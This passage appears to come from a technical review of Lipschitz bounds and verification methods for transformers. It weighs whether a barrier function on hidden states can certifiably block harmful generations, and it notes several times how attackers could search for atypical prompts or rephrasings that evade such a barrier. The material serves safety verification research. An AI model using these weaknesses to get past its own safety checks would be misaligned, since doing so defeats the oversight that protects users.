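*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse and colleagues) keeps the softmax of dot products and limits the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. It divides the scores by k, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of √k. If the coordinates of each vector have a root mean square of 1, the dot product lies between −k and k, so the score lies between −1 and 1. One token among 1,000 can then receive at most about 0.7% of the attention, unless an extra scale factor enlarges the scores, which also enlarges the Lipschitz bound.

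The choice of optimiser matters because a training step can increase a matrix's spectral norm. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, replaces each gradient update with a matrix whose singular values are all about equal. If none of these values exceeds 1, a step with learning rate η changes the spectral norm by at most η. Weight decay with coefficient λ also multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix whose spectral norm starts below 1/λ stays below it. AdamW, the more common optimiser, gives no such limit because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates.

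Newhouse and colleagues compare several ways of enforcing a lower cap on a weight matrix's singular values. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by one number, so it also shrinks singular values that were already small. Their spectral soft cap instead applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once. With α = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but one of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. The soft cap needs only matrix multiplications, because an odd polynomial of a matrix acts directly on its singular values. At each training step, Newhouse and colleagues choose α just large enough to cancel the growth that the Muon optimiser could cause.

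On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with Muon and the soft cap classified 45% of images correctly with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. A network trained with AdamW and weight decay had the same accuracy but a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial perturbations.

On Shakespeare's text, transformers with 2 million parameters reached a lower validation loss than the published baseline, a larger model trained with AdamW. A three-layer model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 and an accuracy of 60%, and one with a bound of about 6 reached 1.20. The baseline had a loss of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that its settings may not be well tuned.

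They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Training used 0.7 billion tokens for every model in the table except the one with the bound of 10^264, which used 2.8 billion. The cap is the largest norm allowed for a weight matrix, with the norm scaled so that a matrix of norm 1 never increases the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's coordinates. The bounds use the largest RMS over all tokens.

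| Model | Cap | Bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, so it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline, which has a loss of 3.28. The last step multiplies the scores by 8, so the bound for the final hidden state is only about 1.25. None of the constrained models uses normalisation layers, and the same architecture diverged during training without a cap.

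Later work has controlled weight norms in larger models, mainly to stabilise training. Muon alone does not keep norms small. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 in a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon at a high learning rate, and norms below 10 with spectral clipping. *Muown* (2026) finds, in a model with 500 million parameters, that a matrix's spectral norm grows along with its largest row norm. Fixing the row norms at their initial values stopped the steady growth and kept training from diverging at the highest learning rate.

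*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) explains that capping a weight matrix's largest singular value need not stop learning, because the smaller singular values can still grow and the direction that the matrix stretches most can still rotate. The argument depends on the assumption that rescaling a weight matrix does not affect the loss, which is only roughly true of real networks.

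The bound for the whole model can be large even when each matrix is limited. Weight decay gives each layer a limit of about 1/λ, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies these limits together. With λ = 0.1, the product over 24 matrices is 10^24. The models of Newhouse and colleagues seem to be the largest language models trained with a stated bound for the whole network.

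### Anchoring a repeated block

Pethick studies models that apply one block T many times and mix the encoded prompt u back in at every pass:

z ← β·u + (1 − β)·T(z), with 0 < β < 1.

If T has constant L, one pass multiplies an existing difference between two states by at most (1 − β)·L and adds at most β times the difference between the prompts. As long as (1 − β)·L is below 1, the effect of earlier passes dies out. For L ≥ 1, two runs whose encoded prompts and starting states differ by at most ε never differ by more than

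ε · β / (1 − (1 − β)·L),

however often the block repeats. For β = ½ and L = 1.5 this is 2ε, whereas the product rule for 64 unanchored passes gives 2 × 10^11 · ε. The formula gives 10ε for L = 1.9 and no bound for L ≥ 2. To keep L that small, Pethick limits the weight matrices and replaces ordinary residual connections with weighted averages. Common models that add the prompt to the state before each pass already follow this scheme with β = ½, but their blocks have no guaranteed L.

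### Penalties without a certificate

JaSMin, the training penalty of Yudin and colleagues, lowers sensitivity but does not guarantee any constant. For each attention head, it finds the largest estimated softmax factor among the rows of attention weights and adds its logarithm to the training loss. This pushes the weights towards either a uniform distribution or a single token. A second version penalises the ratio of this estimate to the estimate for the k-th singular value, which favours weights spread evenly over at least k tokens.

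Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked it by changing pixel values slightly. PGD, which repeatedly follows the gradient, could change each value by up to 4/255, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, by up to 2/255. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes Specformer, which penalises the norms of the query, key and value matrices.

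| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.05 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| Specformer | 90.06 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
| JaSMin, largest factor | 88.83 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| JaSMin, ratio with k = 10 | 91.08 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

The ratio version improved robustness slightly without reducing accuracy. JaSMin also considerably reduced the norm of the network's Jacobian on the test images, while Specformer hardly changed the average norm. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished image classes, the JaSMin setting that performed best against AutoAttack raised accuracy under attack from 6.86% to 11.95% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.00% to 96.37%. The ratio version cannot be used directly in text generators, because their mask leaves the first k − 1 tokens with fewer than k tokens to attend to, which makes the penalty infinite.

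The Jacobian norm at the test images can fall while the worst-case constant rises. Suppose a token attends to two others whose scores differ by 2, which gives a softmax factor of 0.21. Doubling the query–key matrix A widens the gap to 4 and lowers the factor to 0.035, which reduces the penalty. But it also doubles the largest possible score S and makes the layer about twice as steep at inputs where the two scores are equal. A barrier proof has to cover those inputs too, so it cannot use the improvement that JaSMin measures.

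### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Attention cannot select a token without some sensitivity to its input. Suppose a query of length 1 gives one token among n half of the weight, while the other tokens have equal scores. The selected token's score must then exceed theirs by ln(n − 1). This gap is zero when the query is zero, so it grows at a rate of ln(n − 1) as the query lengthens. When the weight is ½, it changes at a quarter of that rate, or 1.7 per unit of query length for 1,000 tokens and 2.9 for 100,000. If the selected value is a distance D from the average of the others, the output changes D times as fast as the weight. The sensitivity required for selection therefore grows logarithmically with sequence length, like the bound for L2 attention, and is far smaller than the bounds of the accurate models.

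Most of the exponent in the 10^264 bound comes from allowing for activations far larger than those measured. If the model has 24 averaged blocks and every matrix has the maximum norm of 16, the rules of Newhouse and colleagues allow each block to enlarge a token about elevenfold. The permitted size then reaches 10^25 by the last layer, and the attention bound grows with the square of the token size. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Using 160 everywhere would still leave a bound of roughly 10^100, because the constants of successive blocks multiply. This would also require a proof that no prompt produces larger activations.

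A more careful analysis can tighten the bound without changing the model. Pethick's bound for a gated MLP uses the fact that the length of a matrix's longest row limits each coordinate of its output. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, this length can be half the spectral norm. The bound also treats the normaliser and the MLP together. The normaliser's slope is small where its output is long, which reduces the bound by another factor of 2. The result can be four times smaller than the bound from spectral norms alone, or about 10^19 times smaller over 32 layers.

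The accuracy a model can reach at a given bound also depends on how training enforces the bound. Using one gated MLP on a synthetic classification task, Pethick compared training methods by their certified radius, the distance within which the bound guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. At 70% accuracy, limiting the spectral norm with Muon gave a radius 1.6 times as large as limiting individual weights with Adam. Adding a limit on row lengths increased the radius by another factor of 1.2 and raised the best accuracy from 77.1% to 79.3%. The row limit made no difference when the task depended on only a few rows.

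The runs with 145 million parameters do not show how tight the bound can be before accuracy drops. Raising the cap from 1 to 8 increased the bound from 10 to at least 10^105 and accuracy from 21.2% to about 36%, but Newhouse and colleagues report no model of this size with a bound in between. They also trained the model with the bound of 10 on no more than 0.7 billion tokens, although the model that matched the baseline needed four times as many. It is therefore unknown how well a language model could do with a bound of 1,000.

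## What the known bounds leave of a barrier guarantee

Checking the barrier condition at one hidden state also certifies a ball around that state. With the bounds known for models that predict text well, this ball is too small to contain any other state a computer can store. Even with a small Lipschitz constant, covering a safe set in 4,096 dimensions takes far too many balls. Several arguments avoid the global constant, but the most successful ones apply only to small models or small sets of inputs, or give up certainty.

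### The certified radius

Suppose the barrier condition holds at h with margin m. It then holds at every state within distance

r = m / (L_b·(L_F + 1 − γ)),

which is about m/(L_b·L_F) when L_F is large. To see what this means in practice, measure distance by the root mean square (RMS) of the coordinates, so that a normalised hidden state has size 1. With L_b = 1, b changes by at most 1 over that distance, so m = 1 is a generous margin. The table uses these values and γ = 0.5.

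| L_F | Where a bound of this size occurs | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Whole model, 145 million parameters, 21.2% accuracy | 0.095 |
| 10^4 | One attention layer with S = 100 and 1,000 tokens | 10^-4 |
| 10^264 | Whole model, 145 million parameters, matching the baseline's 39.4% accuracy | 10^-264 |

The figures are only indicative. The two whole-model bounds, from Newhouse and colleagues, apply to the map from the embeddings to the next-token scores, whereas a barrier argument requires a bound on the map from one hidden state to the next. The bound for one attention layer uses the Euclidean norm.

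A radius of 0.095 is about a tenth of the state's size, which would be useful. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format many language models use to store numbers, rounding can change a coordinate by up to 0.4%, so rounding alone can move the state out of a ball of radius 10^-4. A radius of 10^-264 is far below the smallest gap between two 32-bit numbers, about 10^-45, so the ball contains no stored state except h.

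Sampling is still infeasible with a Lipschitz constant of L_F = 10. At γ = 1, the weakest version of the barrier condition, the sample spacing can be at most one tenth of the radius of the largest ball inside the safe set. Covering a 4,096-dimensional ball at that spacing takes at least 10^4,096 samples, and L_F = 10^4 raises the minimum to 10^16,384. In eight dimensions, a spacing of one tenth of the radius requires at least 10^8 samples, which a computer can handle.

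### Typical text and chosen text

The model is much less sensitive to changes in real inputs than in the worst case, so a Lipschitz constant measured on typical prompts might give a radius large enough to be useful. But the main purpose of a barrier on hidden states is to stop attacks, and an attacker can search for prompts on which the model behaves atypically.

Ordinary rewording can also have abrupt effects. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms, which changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a hidden state into a short list of active features with readable labels, to compare the 20 strongest features before and after a one-word change. The number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one averaged 0.37 over all layers for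 GPT-2 and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to 0.13 and 0.54.

In one example, replacing a word with a synonym shifted the autoencoder features of a request about cultivating a pathogen towards workplace culture. Part of this instability may come from the autoencoders rather than the hidden states. But a learned barrier function also has to extract meaning from hidden states, so it could fail in a similar way.

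A run-time check could let a barrier guarantee rely on a Lipschitz bound that holds only for typical hidden states. The system would refuse to continue whenever the hidden state left a region D that contains the states of ordinary text. The barrier could then use the worst case over D instead of over all inputs, because an attacker who pushes the state out of D gets a refusal. The bound must still hold at every point of D, which measurements cannot establish, and D must be large enough that the system does not refuse ordinary requests.

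### Finitely many prompts

Meyer and colleagues justify bounding the inputs on the grounds that the number of possible prompts is finite. The same fact makes the step map Lipschitz on the set of hidden states that prompts can produce. Let δ be the smallest distance between two different states in this set, and let w be the largest distance between two next states. The Lipschitz constant is then at most w/δ, even if the map jumps whenever the selected token changes.

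With L_F = w/δ, the certified radius is about δ·m/(L_b·w), where L_b·w is the most that b can differ between two next states. Unless the margin m exceeds L_b·w, the radius is smaller than δ, and the ball around a checked state contains no other reachable state. One would then still have to check every prompt, even though a Lipschitz constant exists.

Finiteness is more helpful when each token can change only to one of a few listed alternatives. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to find the exact worst case for one attention head and one linear function of its output. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and vⱼ the number that the linear function assigns to its value vector. The quantity of interest is

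Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A softmax-weighted average of values vⱼ with scores sⱼ exceeds a number λ exactly when Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·(vⱼ − λ) is positive. If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so one can choose the worst alternative for each token separately. Repeating this for different values of λ finds the maximum, and repeating the search for each alternative query covers all cases. With 20 tokens and ten alternatives for each, there are 10^20 prompts but only about 2,000 combinations of a query and a key.

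For a linear barrier function on the output of a single head in the first layer, this would replace the Lipschitz bound with an exact answer. It does not extend directly to later layers, where each token's hidden state depends on the substitutions at other positions, so the choices are no longer independent.

### Bounding the change in b

A barrier proof only needs to control b at the next state, not the whole state. For example, let F(x, y) = (1000x, y/2) and b(x, y) = 1 − |y|, with γ = 0.5. Here L_F = 1,000 and L_b = 1, so the formula certifies a radius of only about 0.0005 for a margin of 0.5. But F stretches only the x direction, and b doesn't depend on x. The margin function q = b(F(h)) − (1 − γ)·b(h) equals 0.5 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and checking one point is enough.

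The Lipschitz constant of q can replace L_b·(L_F + 1 − γ) in the radius formula and is never larger. Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of b(F(h)) at a given state with only one backward pass through the network.

How much this helps depends on whether b responds to the directions the network amplifies. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/64, so the constant would fall by a factor of about 64 if one direction dominated the output changes and the gradient of b were unrelated to it. But a barrier trained to recognise harmful text is probably related to the directions the model uses. In GPT-2's attention heads, Ataei found that the spread of the value vectors in all directions was larger than their spread along the head's normal output by a median factor of 2.4, so looking only at this direction gains little there.

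Computing the exact worst case is also hard. Ataei proves that it is NP-hard for one head and one linear function of its output, even with only two tokens, if both can vary within boxes and one is the query. The difficulty comes from the score, which multiplies two varying vectors. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within 0.5% of the output's range once the score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2. The problem is easy when the query is fixed, but a proof about hidden states usually has to let the query vary too.

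### Local bounds

The Jacobian norm at one state does not bound how much the output can change between that state and those around it. Suppose a query x attends to two fixed tokens, 100 and −100, with A = V = 1. The output is 100·tanh(100x). At x = 0.1 it is almost exactly 100, and its slope is 0.00008. If the output has to stay above 99, the margin is 1, and dividing the margin by the slope would give a safe radius of about 12,000. But the output falls below 99 once x has decreased by 0.074, and at x = −0.1 it is almost exactly −100.

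The global Lipschitz constant is 10,000, the slope at x = 0, and gives a radius of 0.0001. A better method is to choose a trial radius, bound the slope throughout that neighbourhood, and take the smaller of the trial radius and the margin divided by the slope bound. For a trial radius of 0.061, the largest slope is about 16, which certifies the whole neighbourhood. The certified radius is 83% of the true radius and about 600 times the radius from the global constant. Luo and colleagues use "local Lipschitz constant" to mean this kind of supremum over a set, which is what a certificate requires.

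Bounding the slope of attention over a neighbourhood requires knowing how much the attention weights can change there. Ataei proves that if every score stays in an interval of width at most Δ, each weight stays within a factor of e^Δ of its value at the midpoint scores. Combining this result with the attention-dependent Jacobian bound of Yudin and colleagues could give a bound that holds over a neighbourhood instead of at a single input.

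But the neighbourhoods would have to be small. In GPT-2, moving every token vector by 0.4% of its length is typically enough to make the upper and lower bounds on some attention weight differ by a factor of e (about 2.7). The two bounds stay within 10% of each other only if the vectors move by no more than about 0.04%.

For a barrier on hidden states, a local bound would show that the condition still holds under rounding and other small disturbances around a state the model has reached. It would not by itself prove forward invariance, because covering the safe set would take too many neighbourhoods.

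### Sending sets through the network

Set-based methods bound the possible outputs directly instead of using a Lipschitz constant. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes representing the possible inputs as a set, enclosing the output of each layer in turn, and checking the specification on the final set. If that set contains every possible output, a successful check proves that the specification holds for all of those inputs.

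The simplest sets are intervals. Suppose a query between 0.9 and 1.1 attends to two fixed tokens with keys 1 and −1 and values 11 and 9. The scores lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9], so the first weight lies between 0.858 and 0.900 and the second between 0.100 and 0.142. Multiplying each weight by its value and adding the intervals gives an output between 10.34 and 11.18. The true range is 10.72 to 10.80, a tenth as wide. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, although they must sum to 1. Adding this constraint gives the exact range here.

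Interval arithmetic also ignores the dependence between queries and keys. A zonotope preserves it by writing each quantity as a centre plus fixed coefficients times shared variables between −1 and 1. If the query is 1 + 0.1β and the key is 1 − 0.1β, interval arithmetic puts their product between 0.81 and 1.21. When β is treated as shared, the linear terms cancel and the product is 1 − 0.01β², which lies between 0.99 and 1. An ordinary zonotope encloses the squared term using a new variable, while a polynomial zonotope can represent it exactly.

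Curved functions need an approximation. For tanh, Wu and colleagues use the straight line through the endpoints of the input interval and add a new variable for the largest deviation from that line. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives an enclosure for softmax whose outputs share variables. Subtracting one softmax weight from another then accounts for the tendency of one to fall as the other rises.

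A linear barrier function b(z) = w·z + c is easy to check on a zonotope because its minimum there is its value at the centre minus the sum of |w·gⱼ| over the generators gⱼ, the coefficient vectors of the zonotope's variables. If the current and next states use the same variables, one can check the whole barrier condition with the same formula.

In Wu and colleagues' drone simulation, this worst-case check classified the state as safe in 44.4% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% when they checked only the estimated state. In the 4.1% of evaluations that make up the difference, the estimate looked safe but the method could not rule out an unsafe state nearby. The set calculation is rigorous for the encoder but not for the drone's real motion.

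### How far set methods reach in transformers

The product of query and key is a major source of error in bounds for large networks. A common approach encloses the product xy between planes. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], one valid upper plane is x − y + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. A second upper plane, −x + y + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at the opposite corner. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two planes and improves the bounds in most of 1,400 tests on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT.

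In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze models as large as GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They use polynomial zonotopes with the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. The table shows how often they could certify that a token attends most to the same token for every input in a small box. The upper limit on this rate comes from searching for counterexamples.

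| Model and layer | Certified | Upper limit | Intervals | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 2,700 |

They also certified GPT-2 small's next token against the 20 most likely tokens on 45 of 50 inputs, and against the whole vocabulary on 20 of 50. The dimensions they report correspond to eight-token prompts. Boxes with a half-width of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest replacement token, so they contain no other real prompt.

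The results beyond the first layer also depend on an estimate. To limit the number of variables, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding layers by one linear map plus a remainder for the error. They estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the worst input. On a four-layer test model, the bound they could prove on the remainder was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

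Part of the difficulty, according to Ataei, is that most methods bound one operation at a time, so they add up worst cases that no single input can produce together. For example, LayerNorm computes a variance over 768 coordinates, and bounding the square of each coordinate separately can overestimate the variance caused by a small perturbation by a factor of 767. For the curved part of GPT-2's transformer blocks, this effect is predicted to cause a median overestimate by a factor of 140, and the tested method did somewhat worse than predicted at the smaller perturbations.

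Treating a whole attention head as one optimisation problem gives much tighter bounds. When every token could move by 1% of its length, the bound exceeded the effect of the best attack found by a median of 10% of the output's range, compared with 217% for a standard linear method and 1,920% for intervals. The calculation typically took 22 seconds for a single head with five tokens, and Ataei leaves the extension to several layers open.

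Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They propose to verify each block separately, by choosing a box of hidden states for every layer and proving that each block maps its box into the next. If b is also nonnegative on every box, these proofs would give a complete barrier guarantee across layers without a Lipschitz constant. A guarantee across tokens would require one set of states that maps into itself for every token the decoder might choose.

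Boxes built from the hidden states of sample inputs are still too small for the proof to link one block to the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is too small by a factor of about five. Enlarging one box also enlarges the range of its block's outputs, so the next box may have to grow as well. One suggested remedy is to retrain the blocks to make them less sensitive to changes in their inputs.

### Guarantees with a probability

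Random testing needs no Lipschitz constant, and the bound it gives does not depend on the dimension. Suppose someone draws N conversations independently from a fixed distribution, and the hidden states stay in the safe set in all of them. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With 95% confidence, p is therefore at most about 3/N, or 0.03% for 10,000 conversations.

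Such a test bounds how often a barrier fails for prompts from that distribution. Each trial has to run the whole conversation, because testing single steps from typical states would miss unusual states that the model reaches later. The bound does not apply to attackers, because someone who finds a violating prompt can send it every time.

The probability can instead refer to the model's random choice of tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It checks statements in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "an unsafe word appears within ten tokens with probability below 1%". For a barrier, one could calculate the probability that b stays nonnegative over the next few tokens.

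This guarantee would hold for the given prompt even if an attacker wrote it, but every prompt needs a new calculation. With only three possible tokens per step, there are 59,049 continuations of ten tokens and about 5 × 10^47 of 100 tokens. Ignoring unlikely tokens makes the calculation smaller but leaves some continuations unchecked. If the retained tokens have 99% of the probability at each step, the continuations made only of those tokens have about 37% of the total probability after 100 steps.

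*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can shift the average output of parts of the model, and that correcting this shift increases the share of examples with a robustness certificate. A similar certificate for a barrier would cover users who happen to phrase a request differently, but not someone who searches for a phrasing that fails.

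Suppose the defender uses randomised smoothing, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of h before each step, and the next state is then safe with probability p. By a standard result, the next state is safe with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) from any state within Euclidean distance r of h, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This bound holds for every step map, including one that jumps when the selected token changes. If p is 0.999, the probability is at least 0.98 from every state within distance σ of h.

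For a hidden state of RMS size 1, noise with σ = 0.1 is a tenth as large as the state, and the model would have to work well with it. In 4,096 dimensions, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 is an RMS distance of 0.0016, which is 16 times the radius for L_F = 10^4 and about a sixtieth of the radius for L_F = 10. The risk would also accumulate from token to token. A 0.982 probability of staying safe at each step guarantees only a 16% chance of staying safe for 100 tokens.
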